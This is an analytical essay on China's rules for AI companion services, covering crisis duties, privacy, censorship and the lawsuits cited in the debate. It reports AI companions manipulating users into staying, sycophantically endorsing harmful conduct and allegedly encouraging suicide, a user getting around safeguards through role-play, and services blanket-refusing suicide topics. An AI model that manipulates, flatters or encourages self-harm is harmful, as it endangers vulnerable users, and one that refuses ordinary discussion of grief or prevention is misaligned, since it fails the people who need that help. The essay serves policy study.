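| Suicide, self-harm and similar extreme situations | Human takeover; prompt steps to contact guardian or emergency contact (Art. 11) | Intervention with assistance or other necessary measures; prompt contact with guardian or emergency contact (Art. 13) |
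| Major financial loss | Soothing reply and professional help for all; notice to emergency contact for older users (Arts. 11, 13) | Intervention and prompt contact for all (Art. 13) |
| Contact details | Required at registration for minors and older users (Art. 11) | Required of all users (Art. 12) |
| Older users in danger | Notify emergency contact; provide psychological aid or emergency rescue channels (Art. 13) | General crisis duties (Art. 13); guidance, warnings and answers to requests (Art. 15) |
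| Guardian alerts | In real time (Art. 12) | No mention of real time (Art. 14) |
| Serious safety problems | Restrict, suspend or end service to the user concerned; keep records; report to authorities (Art. 23) | Restrict or suspend the faulty service; keep records (Art. 24) |

The largest omission is human takeover, in which a member of staff replaces the AI in the conversation. William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* interpreted it as a capability every provider had to possess, which would have been stricter than a duty to do its best. Even a small app would have needed someone available at all hours. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* expected providers to find the draft's provisions extremely difficult to implement, which may be one reason human takeover was dropped. Providers may still bring in a trained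 person, which is a natural form of assistance, but they can also choose another form.

The final version also no longer requires preset reply templates, so providers can let the model write the reply or continue to use fixed text. A template lets the provider control the wording during a crisis, but it may sound cold to someone who has talked to a lively character for months. If the model writes the reply, the content ban still applies to it.

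The Measures also drop the draft's express duty to offer routes to professional help. Providers could give users China's national number, 12356, which 谢 (2026), in *12356这条24小时心理援助热线背后*, describes as a 24-hour psychological help service on which 16 of every 100 calls are a matter of life and death. The Measures do not name 12356 or any other service. Encouraging a user to "talk to someone you trust" would arguably satisfy the lower level, but including a number to ring is more useful and costs the provider nothing extra.

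The final Measures are stricter than the draft in two ways. First, they put major property losses on the same level as suicide for all users. Under the draft, a threat to an ordinary adult's property required only a calming reply and an offer of professional help, and the provider had to notify a contact only if the user was older. Second, the final Measures require providers to collect contact details from all users. The draft required providers to contact someone when any user was in an extreme situation, but it did not require them to collect contact details from ordinary adults, so they might have had no one to call.

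The final version replaced some specific protection for older users with the general rule. The draft's Article 13 required providers to notify an older user's emergency contact if a danger to life, health or property arose during use, even if the danger was not extreme or the loss not major. Providers also had to offer a route to psychological aid or emergency rescue, which was the most direct reference to emergency services in either version.

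The final rules also drop the express duty to assess users' emotions, but providers must still watch for distress because they have to respond to extreme emotion when they find it. Xinhua (2026) summarized the final rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. The draft dealt with addiction in the same sentence as extreme emotion. Article 18 now covers it separately and requires providers to remind users who show signs of over-dependence, prominently, that an AI is writing the replies.

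The change to the reporting duty matters most for users who are afraid to speak. Article 23 of the draft applied when a provider found that a user had a "major safety hazard" (重大安全隐患), a phrase that could cover users in danger as well as those who endangered others. The provider would have had to restrict, suspend or end the service for that user and then report to the authorities. A suicidal person could therefore have lost a companion and been reported to the authorities on the same day. Article 24 of the final Measures concerns major risks in the service itself, such as a faulty update that makes a character encourage self-harm. It requires the provider to restrict or suspend the service and keep records, but not to report to the authorities.

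### An evening's conversation

Lin is an invented 34-year-old user who lives alone and talks most evenings with an AI partner. When she registered, she gave her age and named her sister as her emergency contact.

At eight o'clock Lin writes that her manager humiliated her in a meeting. She is upset, but nothing suggests extreme emotion or danger. The provider's general duty to identify risks and the content ban both apply, as they always do. Otherwise the companion can simply let her talk about it.

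By nine she has sent a dozen messages in a few minutes, saying she can't stop crying and can't imagine getting through the week. This probably counts as extreme emotion, so the companion must calm her and encourage her to seek help. It could give her the 12356 number and suggest that she call her sister. The provider does not yet have to call the sister.

At half past nine Lin says she sometimes hopes she won't wake up. Under the draft, this might well have counted as a high-risk tendency, which would have required the provider to offer professional help. Under the final Measures, her statement remains at the lower level because she has not clearly shown that she intends to act. The companion should encourage her again to seek help, more firmly than before. A careful provider would also have a staff member review the conversation, though Article 13 does not require it.

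By 10 p.m. she has been using the app for two hours without a break, so Article 18 requires the provider to remind her about the time. A standard pop-up would be badly timed, but the provider may put the reminder in the dialogue instead. The companion could mention how late it is getting and ask whether her sister is still awake.

A little later, Lin says that she transferred 300,000 yuan that afternoon, nearly all her savings, to a man who promised to invest it and has since stopped answering. Because she has already suffered a major financial loss, the higher level applies. Useful assistance would include telling her to call her bank and the police at once, while it may still be possible to stop the money. The provider must also contact her sister promptly. Lin begs the companion not to tell her family. Article 13 has no exception for a user who objects, but the duty to protect privacy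 still limits what the provider says. The sister needs to know that Lin has had a serious loss and needs help tonight, but not that she has an artificial partner.

At twenty to eleven Lin writes that she has decided to end her life tonight. On the better reading of the rules, this statement is enough to trigger the higher level again, this time because of a danger to her life. The earlier call to the sister about the money is not enough, because she may have decided to ring back in the morning. The provider has to contact the sister again and make the urgency clear. It also has to intervene in the conversation, for example by connecting Lin directly to a crisis counsellor.

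Lin then types the command to leave. Article 19 requires the provider to let her go, and a character that pleaded with her to stay would be hard to reconcile with that rule, even if the motive were good. But the duty to contact the sister continues after the app closes. If the sister doesn't answer, Article 13 gives no next step.

### Undefined terms and missing steps

The rules do not define "extreme emotion". It could cover a user who is weeping after a funeral, shouting at the character or making wild plans after three nights without sleep. City-Yuwa translates the term as extreme ups and downs of mood, which would leave out someone who has been flat and hopeless for weeks. The Chinese phrase 极端情绪, which the draft used and 段 and colleagues repeat, refers to emotion more generally and would not exclude that person. Since the required response is only kind words and encouragement, providers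 lose little by interpreting the term broadly.

"Promptly" is equally open to interpretation. For a generated reply, it can hardly mean more than seconds. For a phone call, a regulator would have to consider how immediate the danger was and what the provider could reasonably do. An automatic text message is fast, but a sleeping relative may not see it until morning. The Measures do not specify which channel to use, how many attempts to make or who must make the call.

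Assistance could mean a hotline number, a conversation with staff or help with freezing a bank transfer. The structure of Article 13 suggests a minimum. The provider must already soothe the user and encourage them to seek help at the lower level, so repeating that message at the higher level should not count as intervention. The provider has to do something more, and it should suit the danger, since advice about a bank transfer would not help someone who has taken an overdose.

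The examples of danger are also open-ended, so besides suicide and self-harm, an extreme situation could include a heart attack or an assault by someone in the user's home. The crisis duties probably do not cover a user's threat to kill another person. Such a threat endangers a life, but Article 13 opens with the risks that users themselves face.

Some users have no one to name as a contact. A provider that never asks for a contact breaches Article 12. If it asks and the user leaves the field empty or enters a false number, the Measures do not specify whether the provider must refuse service. Refusal would exclude isolated people, who may be among the users most attached to an AI companion. A provider that serves a user without a contact must still assist that user in an extreme situation, and its assistance matters more because there is no contact to reach.

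The named contact may also be the source of the danger. A 15-year-old might tell an AI companion that he wants to die because his father beats him, and the father might be the guardian on file. Article 13 has no exception for this, but it says "guardian or emergency contact", so a provider with details for both can call the other person. If it has only the father's number, following the rule literally could put the boy at greater risk. The provider would have a good argument that the duty to protect users from safety risks should guide how it carries out the rest of the article, and that it should contact the police or child-protection services instead, though no official guidance confirms this.

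Article 13 never expressly requires a provider to call the police or an ambulance. In Lin's case, after her sister has failed to answer, such a call may be the only measure left that could help. A regulator could then argue that it was one of the "necessary measures" for intervening. The provider could reply that the issuing bodies removed a duty to report to the authorities from the draft, but this reply is weak because that provision concerned restricting and reporting users, not sending help. Sending help could also be difficult in practice, because the provider may know Lin's phone number but not where she is.

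The rules contain no specific procedure for false alarms. Article 21 gives users a general right to complain and receive an answer, but the provider may already have mistaken a user's song lyrics for suicidal intent and alerted his mother. Cui wants risk detection to include human review and a way to correct errors. She also proposes graded intervention. Ordinary use would require only notices, signs of over-dependence would lead to stronger reminders and adjustments to the interaction, and the provider would contact another person only in the extreme situations described in Article 13.

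Courts may supply some of the missing definitions. Cui suggests that when a user or family sues a provider, courts should judge the provider against its duties to identify risks and intervene. They would also consider whether the danger was foreseeable, whether the safeguards worked and whether the failure caused the harm. Cui wants families to be able to use the conversation logs and risk-handling records that regulators collect in their investigations, because families would otherwise struggle to prove what happened inside the service. In Lin's case, such records could show when the system flagged her message and how long the provider took to ring her sister.

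## The case for the rules as regulators and their supporters make it

When the Measures took effect, a CAC official said they aimed to promote the sound development of human-like services, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), which reports the statement, lists cybersecurity, information security and emotional dependence among the risks behind the rules. Neither list mentions suicide. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, summarises the draft's more personal aim as ensuring that AI serves human well-being and does not alienate people's emotions or distort their understanding.

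Supporters also make an economic argument. A Xinhua commentary, *恪守向上向善 AI产业方能行稳致远* (2026), compares the rules to a seat belt for the industry rather than a brake. Chen Liang, who heads the school of AI law at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Xinhua that companies would stop trying to maximise immersion and would instead invest in services with more social value. This may be a good reason to regulate the industry, but it doesn't explain why a provider should phone a suicidal user's relative. Supporters justify such calls with an argument about emotional influence.

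### From content safety to emotional safety

Winston Ma, an adjunct professor at New York University's law school, told CNBC that the draft marked "a leap from content safety to emotional safety" (Wilkins, *China Planning Crackdown on AI That Harms Mental Health of Users*). Chen Zihan likewise distinguishes a single unlawful message from manipulation that builds up over many lawful ones. 段 and colleagues also see the final Measures as the first Chinese rules aimed mainly at "anthropomorphic inducement" (拟人化诱导), the influence a system gains by seeming human.

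Ma was talking about the draft. In the final text, his description fits the crisis duties and the ban on inducing dependence better than it fits the content ban.

Several supporters have contributed to the argument for emotional safety. They argue that a service that keeps up an emotional relationship gains influence over the user, and that people in distress are least able to resist that influence or protect themselves. Since often only the provider can see the conversation, they say the provider must act when it sees danger as well as avoid causing harm. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, has set out much of this argument in detail.

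### How a companion gains influence

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), a journal article comparing Chinese and American rules, Xin explains how the attachment forms. A language model learns emotional patterns from human writing, and training on human feedback then steers it towards replies that people like. Long-term memory keeps its character consistent. The user starts to treat the character as a person and confides in it, which gives the service more material for tailoring its replies. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, similarly told Science and Technology Daily in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that memory and assigned roles can easily make users feel they are talking to a real person.

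Providers have a commercial reason to encourage this. Ai Qi, a media lecturer at Shandong Normal University, told Xinhua in *AI陪伴“火”了，靠谱吗？* (2026) that people use companion products more often than AI tools and are more likely to become paying subscribers. Ai added that data about users' emotions helps companies predict behaviour.

Xin's most direct evidence that apps influence users is a 2025 Harvard Business School study of how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Some apps replied that the user was leaving too soon, acted neglected or hinted that the user would miss something. Users often stayed, partly out of politeness. The study shows that an app can affect how long someone talks, but not that it can affect whether someone harms themselves, which is a far bigger decision.

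Many users also know that they are dealing with an AI. Zhao Yu, a professor at Zhejiang University, followed 72 young people with AI partners for a year and described the results in *向AI追问“你爱我吗”* (2026). All of them tested their partners to some degree. Some faked amnesia or invented a rival, and others asked whether the partner would still love them without its programming. One user wanted the love to be real because they longed to be loved, but common sense made them doubt it. Zhao found that many users could reflect in this way, so it would be wrong to treat them all as dupes.

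But people can become attached to a character even when they know it is a program. Liu Shuliang and Chen Xi give an early example in a Guangming Daily commentary, *警惕AI陪伴成为情绪刚需* (2026). Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Zhao also reports that when a company withdrew an older model, many users grieved as if after a break-up. So the claim about influence is sound if it means that these services can affect the feelings and habits of well-informed users. The secretary's case and Zhao's study of 72 users can't show how often that influence becomes dangerous.

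### Why distress makes users more vulnerable

Xin cites studies of the companion app Replika in which people were more likely to become attached to it when they had suffered a setback, felt distressed or lacked company. Such users may then lose the correction that other relationships provide, because a system trained to please may not disagree with a desperate person the way a friend might. *我们还是理性人吗？* (2026), a longer study by Xin and colleagues, cites an evaluation in which 11 leading models endorsed users' conduct about 49% more often than people did, even when that conduct involved deception or harm.

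The link between distress and attachment doesn't show that AI makes distress worse, because lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI companion. Some of them also benefit. Liu and Chen mention research in which users reported less loneliness, more support and a place to express themselves without being judged. A companion may be better than nothing for someone who has nobody to call in the middle of the night. Supporters of the crisis duties can accept all of this, because a companion's response in an emergency matters more if the user has nobody else. These points are harder to reconcile with limits on attachment itself.

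Supporters also disagree about who is vulnerable. Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan, told Xinhua that children and older adults are especially prone to attachment because AI is always available, patient and compliant. Xin and colleagues argue that adults are vulnerable too. They cite a study of 6,396 Reddit discussions in which users, mostly adults, described dependence and something like withdrawal. The study shows that some adults have these problems, but it cannot show how common the problems are because people who post about them are not a representative sample.

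The same report points out that loneliness and mental fragility come and go, so the law can't define them as clearly as it can define age. This is a good argument for crisis duties that cover everyone, as those in Article 13 do, because an adult who was well when registering may be in danger six months later.

### What only the provider can see

*Heart meets bot* (Lu Yan, 2026) describes a 15-year-old girl in treatment for emotional difficulties at Beijing Anding Hospital who kept mentioning a friend she could not live without. Her therapist learned that the friend was a chatbot only after persistent questioning. The article does not say that the girl harmed herself. Her case shows that even a therapist may not know about a relationship that the chatbot's provider has on record in full.

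A service can have a record of a conversation without understanding it, however, and a large service depends on software to pick out the dangerous exchanges. Zhang Jiyu, who directs a law and technology institute at Renmin University, told Xinhua that such tools could help identify risks, offer support in milder cases and alert a contact in serious ones. That is a reasonable hope, but the argument holds only if the tools work well enough.

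The provider also sees only part of the user's life. It may not know whether a farewell letter belongs to a novel, whether the user is already seeing a doctor or whether their mother is in the next room. The family may know all this but not what the user has told the companion. This is a reason to bring the provider and the family together, as Article 13 does, and for the provider to be modest about its own judgement.

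A privacy objection to checking messages for signs of danger is weak if the provider already analyses the same messages to personalise replies or sell subscriptions. The objection is stronger when the provider alerts a relative, because the information then leaves the service.

### From avoiding harm to giving help

The case for the content ban depends little on this argument. A service should not encourage suicide even if it has no special influence over the user. A duty to help is harder to justify, because the law in many countries doesn't require a passer-by to rescue a stranger. Supporters can answer that a companion provider, unlike a passer-by, has invited the user to confide in it, makes money from the relationship, and may be the only party that knows about the danger.

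This is a strong reason for the provider to act, but it does not settle how. Giving the user a hotline number leaves the decision to them, while calling a relative reveals a secret, sometimes against the user's wishes, and is justified only if it is likely to help. Xin acknowledged the difficulty in an interview with Legal Affairs Reference, saying that the balance between users' autonomy and their protection was a key question to keep working on in the Chinese model.

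### The American death cases

Supporters most often point to deaths in the United States. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent company. Her complaint, as Xin and colleagues summarise it, alleges that the company designed its characters to pass as human, with typing signals, lifelike voices and claims to be real people. It also alleges that the service never alerted his family, although he repeatedly told characters that he wanted to die. In the last conversation he spoke of coming home, which the complaint alleges meant dying, and the character urged him to come soon.

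In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway allowed the product liability claims to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She did not decide whether the app had caused the death, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the alleged facts are true. Character.AI and Google settled this case and four related ones in January 2026. The settlement ended the case before any court had found the companies liable, so Xin and colleagues overstate the outcome when they call it the first in which a platform bore substantive liability for a death linked to an AI companion.

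The best-known suit over ChatGPT concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, and OpenAI allegedly did not intervene. The complaint also says that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright but was instructed only to take care in conversations about suicide.

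OpenAI denies responsibility. It says the boy got around its safeguards, for example through role-play, and broke its terms of use. It also says he had been seriously suicidal for years before using ChatGPT and had found information on other websites. The case was still in pretrial proceedings in July 2026, when Xin and colleagues published their report. If the parents can prove their claims about the flags, the case will be powerful evidence for a duty to act, because it will show that a provider's own systems had detected the danger.

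Other accounts need similar caution. Wilkins states as fact that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old man to cut himself off from family and friends before his suicide, but mentions no court finding to that effect.

Xin also discusses a Belgian man in his thirties who died in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. He was extremely anxious about the environment and had offered to sacrifice himself if AI would save the planet. His widow, who read the conversations afterwards, said the chatbot had encouraged him, and she believes he would still be alive without them. Her account deserves to be taken seriously, but it is a bereaved relative's judgement, and Xin's source for the case is a news report, not a court ruling or an official investigation.

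### Chinese cases

贾 and 龙 wrote in January 2026 that media reports of extreme incidents had made regulation more urgent for the government. The Chinese incidents that supporters describe are less well documented than the American ones. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, mentions a teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under the influence of its suggestive conversation. The lawyers give no name, date or source, so nobody can check whether the chatbot encouraged her or whether she had harmed herself before.

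CNR's 2025 report about the ten-year-old girl is more specific, since it describes an app steering her towards self-harm. It is good evidence that a Chinese service could produce the kind of reply that Article 8(2) now bans. Neither account describes a death.

### What the cases can show about cause

Chat logs can prove what a chatbot wrote, and a provider's internal records can prove what the provider had detected. One authentic log is enough to show that a chatbot can encourage suicide, which is a good reason to ban such replies, but it cannot show whether a user who died would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

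People who die by suicide have often had several difficulties at once, as OpenAI stresses in its defence in the Raine case. The cases that reach the public are also skewed, because a family may sue after finding a terrible conversation, but someone who felt better after talking to a companion has no reason to. Among tens of millions of users, some would die by suicide in any year even if the services had no effect. To find out whether companions raise or lower the risk, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, or compare different ways of responding.

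In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in a young woman's mental illness, and awarded her $6 million. Xin and colleagues cite the verdict as a sign that juries may accept arguments about harmful design. A substantial factor need not be the only cause, so a chatbot company could also be liable for the death of someone who was already ill. But the verdict was about social media, and it doesn't establish what caused the deaths in the chatbot cases.

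### The 2025 survey of minors

For a China Youth and Children Research Center survey, Sun Hongyan and her team questioned 8,563 primary and secondary school pupils, 61.7% of whom had used AI. Lu reports that 35.2% chose to chat with AI or confide in it, a figure that includes both casual conversation and intimate disclosure. Among the AI users, 46.4% said they would take their worries to a chatbot rather than to someone close to them, and 21.5% would rather talk to AI than to real people.

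If the last two figures are both shares of AI users, they come to about 29% and 13% of all the pupils. The wording of the last answer also matters, because Xinhua's version, wanting to chat only with AI, sounds like withdrawal from human company, while Lu's describes a preference. A child can prefer a chatbot for some conversations and still have friends.

Sun told China Economic Weekly that her team had expected AI to spread quickly among pupils, but not that so many, and such young ones, would use it for emotional company. She warned that both children and adults could become trapped in an "emotional cocoon". The survey cannot test that warning because it covered only one point in time, so it cannot show whether AI made children more withdrawn or withdrawn children turned to AI.

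The survey supports a limited argument for the crisis duties. If millions of children take their worries to AI, some will do so when they are in danger, and the service needs to be ready. The survey is not evidence that AI causes self-harm, because none of the reported figures concerns self-harm, suicidal thoughts or what the chatbots replied.

### Social relationships and individual choice

Xin thinks Chinese and American rules start from different ideas of the user. She compares the CAC's draft with laws in New York and California, which require companion services to refer users to crisis help if they express suicidal thoughts. In her account, the American laws treat users as rational individuals who can decide how close to get once they know they are talking to a machine, and the law intervenes mainly when there is a risk of suicide or self-harm. Her example is a clause against rewards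 that encourage minors to keep chatting. Legislators removed it from the California bill after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government action.

According to Xin, Chinese regulation treats the user as part of a family and a society. An AI companion that draws someone away from other people is therefore a public concern, even if the user is content and nobody is in immediate danger. The same idea explains why the provider must contact a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis. Xin argues that the American approach leaves people to deal alone with harms the service helped create.

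The contrast is convincing on emotional dependence, which the Measures regulate for adults and the two American laws largely do not. It is weaker on suicide, where both countries require providers to respond. They differ mainly in who is supposed to help. The American laws have providers refer the user to a crisis service, while the Measures have them involve someone the user knows, so the Chinese approach depends on the user having someone they can trust.

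Xin's comparison also makes the Chinese rules look more protective than the final version is. She praises the draft's graduated crisis response, including the human takeover that the final Measures dropped. She notes that the final text also drops a ban on imitating older users' relatives. China relies on individual choice as well, for example by letting users pick their own emergency contact. Xin writes that neither country's approach has yet proved effective.

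## Objections that the rules demand too much or protect too little

Critics of the Measures want opposite changes. Some think the rules make providers read users' most private messages and censor what they may talk about. Others think the rules fail to protect some of the people most at risk and require too little help for users in crisis. Much of the criticism dates from early 2026 and concerns the draft, so parts of it apply only loosely to the final text.

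### A stranger in a private conversation

Jeremy Daum is a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and, according to The Wire China, founded China Law Translate, a website that translates and analyses Chinese laws. He objected to the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan report his argument that users who believed they were confiding in private could end up worse off if someone else suddenly joined in.

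People sometimes tell a chatbot what they can't bring themselves to tell anyone else. If an employee then starts replying, the user discovers that a stranger knows the secret and that the company could read the conversation all along. A user who feels ashamed or betrayed may close the app, and the provider loses its only direct way to reach a person in danger.

Sofi (2026), in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, defended the draft's requirement to involve a human in a crisis. In a crisis, a therapist has to challenge distorted thinking and tell the client not to do something harmful. A companion that has spent months agreeing with its user has been doing the opposite, and a stock message with a hotline number does not undo that. This is a good reason to involve a trained person, but the draft set no qualifications, so a provider could have used a customer-service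 agent.

The rules no longer require providers to put a member of staff into the chat, which answers Daum's objection to human takeover as literally stated. But providers must still contact a guardian or emergency contact, which also brings another person into a private matter. Some users will mind this more, because a mother or flatmate will still know about it afterwards, whereas they need never deal with the staff member again. On the other hand, the user has usually chosen the contact, and a relative can come in person.

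Much of the harm Daum describes comes from surprise. Providers can reduce this harm by explaining at registration what they will do in an emergency, and by asking before they connect a user to a counsellor. But a user who has been told that mentioning suicide may lead to a call to her sister has a reason not to mention it. The final text leaves providers to decide how to handle this.

### Whether providers can do what the rules ask

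In Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*, Zhao Wenya of Beijing Ocean Law Firm called the draft's safety obligations "very strict". Zhao's main doubt was technical, since algorithms would have to get better at reading cues in human language, such as those that reveal suicidal intent. Sofi supports the draft's approach but agrees that this is hard. A system must not confuse "I'm dying of embarrassment" with a real threat, and emergency outreach to someone who was joking can do harm. Users who want to avoid detection can also phrase distress in ways a keyword filter misses.

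The burden of human takeover would have depended on the size of the service. Sixth Tone reports that Xingye, a character-chat app from the company MiniMax, had 4.6 million monthly active users in December 2025. If one in a thousand of them needed a takeover each month and each case took an hour (both figures are invented for illustration), the work would have taken about 150 hours of staff time a day, or 19 eight-hour shifts. Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, brought in more than $18.7 million in the first nine months of 2025, so MiniMax could probably have paid for this. A start-up with 20,000 users would have had few cases but would still have needed staff on duty around the clock.

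ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* discusses a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm, who expected AI companies to object collectively to the draft's very high obligations. Chen's detailed complaints were mostly about training data. Existing standards let a company train on users' conversations by default if users could opt out within four clicks, but the draft required each user's separate consent. Companies got much of what they wanted in the interim regulations, where Article 16 requires separate consent only for conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026).

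The remaining restriction makes crisis detectors harder to train. Real conversations about suicide are among the best material for teaching a system to tell despair from exaggeration, but they are very likely to contain sensitive data. Without separate consent, a provider has to use other material, such as invented dialogues, which may not resemble the way frightened people write.

Geopolitechs calls the removal of human takeover and other rigid requirements pragmatic. ChinAI identifies the blog's writer as an analyst at a large Chinese technology company, so this is partly the regulated industry's view. Geopolitechs also notes that the final version added heavier penalties when users' life or health is harmed. A provider can now choose how to intervene, but it may learn only after a death whether the regulator accepts its choice. Zhao's objection still applies after the changes, because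 a provider has to notice the danger before it can act.

### What the privacy law allows

Sofi thinks requiring platforms to continuously assess users' psychological state would raise surveillance concerns, and would prefer a duty that begins when a service detects crisis language. The final Measures are closer to this because they drop the draft's duty to assess emotions. But this improves privacy only to a limited extent, because a service can't detect crisis language without scanning everyone's messages. The narrower duty mainly affects what the provider records about a user's moods.

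Article 28 of China's Personal Information Protection Law defines sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or safety, such as health data. A message about wanting to die almost certainly qualifies. A company may process such information only if it has a specific purpose, a sufficient need and strict safeguards. If it relies on the user's consent, Article 29 requires separate consent, so a ticked box at the bottom of a long service agreement is not enough.

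Article 13 of the law waives the consent requirement in emergencies, which covers a provider that calls a relative after a user announces a suicide plan. But the provider also scanned months of ordinary conversation before then, when there was no emergency, and for that it needs separate consent or another legal basis. It could argue that scanning is necessary to fulfil a statutory duty, which the law also accepts, but a departmental rule such as the Measures is a weaker source for such a duty than an act of the legislature.

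The law also imposes duties that the Measures do not mention. If an emergency prevents a provider from informing the user, Article 18 requires it to do so promptly once the emergency has passed. A user should therefore learn from the provider that it called her sister, for example, and what it disclosed. Article 6 limits collection to the minimum needed for the purpose, which counts against keeping a running file on every user's emotions in case it proves useful.

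Emergency contacts have privacy interests too. A user gives a companion app a friend's name and number, and the friend may never find out. Because the Measures require every user to provide a contact, a popular app will collect the details of many people who have never used it.

Teenagers' interests can conflict with those of their parents. Geopolitechs imagined a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years, until a parent who suspects addiction asks the platform to delete the entire chat history. The draft expressly allowed guardians to request this. Article 16 of the final rules gives users the option of deletion and does not mention guardians, but the State Council's regulations on protecting minors online still let guardians request it. The final rules also require a guardian's consent to data processing only for children under 14, in line with the privacy law. Guardians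 of older teenagers can still receive safety alerts and an overview of how their child uses the service, which will make some teenagers safer but lead others to stop confiding in the companion.

Chinese privacy law supports a brief alert in an emergency much better than constant monitoring. A provider can defend scanning messages automatically if it keeps only the flagged ones and tells users plainly that it does so, but it can't defend building emotional profiles by describing them as crisis prevention.

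### Whether services will refuse to discuss suicide

The content ban penalises hints at suicide, but nothing in Article 8 penalises silence, so a cautious provider may decide that refusing is the safest answer to any mention of the subject. 贾 and 龙 expected the draft to restrict freedom of content because regulators could punish a provider when its AI wrote something it should not have. The phrase "hint at" adds to the pressure to refuse because a provider can't be sure in advance what counts as a hint.

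Refusals can hurt people the ban is meant to protect. If a man writes about his brother's suicide for the first time and the companion replies that it can't discuss the topic, he may conclude that nobody wants to hear about it.

Article 13 partly meets this objection, because a bare refusal to a user in extreme emotion breaches the crisis duties. But this protects only users in extreme distress. The bereaved brother may write calmly, and so may a nurse preparing a talk on prevention or someone who has had a passing thought of death. The provider risks little under the Measures by refusing all of them. Even in a crisis, it could reply to every message with the same two sentences and a telephone number. This would arguably satisfy the lower level of Article 13, but it would end any real conversation.

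A technical standard could correct this without a change to the Measures. Singer and Sheehan describe how the 2023 rules on generative AI set general requirements for models' output, and TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests several months later. The 2024 document addresses excessive refusal as well as harmful answers. It calls for one bank of questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of the second. A standard for human-like services could add questions about grief, prevention and suicide statistics to the bank that models should answer.

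### Political censorship in the same article

The ban on encouraging suicide is the second item in Article 8. The first forbids content that incites subversion, undermines national unity, spreads rumours, conflicts with core socialist values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Sofi thinks such controls would probably be unconstitutional in the United States, and cites them as a reason not to copy the Chinese rules wholesale.

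Critics have reason to worry about more than appearances, because despair can have political causes. A farmer who lost his land to a local government project and petitioned for years without success might tell an AI companion that he wants to die, and blame named officials. The provider's filter for enforcing the first item may cut off the conversation just as he explains why he is desperate. Article 13 would still require the provider to respond to him, but its system would have been trained to avoid his reasons.

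The monitoring raises a similar concern, because a company that has software, reviewers and stored logs for finding suicidal messages can also use them to find political ones. The CAC leads supervision of both. The final Measures no longer require providers to report a user with a "major safety hazard", but the 2023 rules still require them to report people who use generative AI for illegal activities. Confiding in a companion is not illegal, but a frightened user may still worry about being reported.

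Supporters can reply that Article 8 did not create these controls. The 2023 rules already impose much the same political restrictions on every public chatbot, so deleting the first item would let chatbots say almost nothing new. Xin treats the combination as deliberate. In her account, Chinese regulators recognise that users in an artificial relationship are vulnerable and want designers to build social values into the system, while the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool. She is right that a companion is never entirely neutral, since even telling a desperate person that life is worth living expresses a value, but it doesn't follow that the state should also decide what the companion may say about history or officials.

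FDD (2026), an American national security think tank, notes that the Measures make national security a core objective, but it compares China's early action favourably with a fragmented American response. It is reasonable to support the ban on encouraging suicide and reject the item listed above it, but the two are harder to separate in practice because the same staff and software enforce both.

### When a service closes

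Strict rules can also lead a company to withdraw a service that people depend on. Just Security reports that Chinese users had ten days' notice before the largest platforms shut down their customised characters in July 2026, some of which were modelled on dead relatives or partners. Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes one user, Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Some parents were relieved. The Measures did not order companies to remove every adult's companion, but Just Security argues that this kind of regulation can push platforms into fast, blunt decisions when they are unsure what it requires.

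Critics who want more protection can cite the same events. Article 20 requires a provider to announce a closure in advance, or promptly afterwards if advance notice is impossible. It sets no minimum notice period and does not require the provider to look after users whom the closure may put at risk. The announcement could bring on a crisis in someone whose only confidant is the character, and once the service has closed, the provider can no longer watch for one. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI companions, as well as dealing with misuse of AI.

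### Adults whose mental condition puts them at risk

Legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University support the Measures but object that age alone decides who gets special protection. China's Civil Code considers both age and mental state when determining whether a person can make legally binding decisions. The EU's AI Act considers age, disability and a person's social or economic situation.

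董 and 汪 mention an American lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoia of a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself. He had a long history of alcohol abuse, self-harm and mental-health problems. The Measures would have treated him like any other adult, since he was too old for minor mode and Article 15 covers elderly users, which in Chinese law generally means people aged 60 or over.

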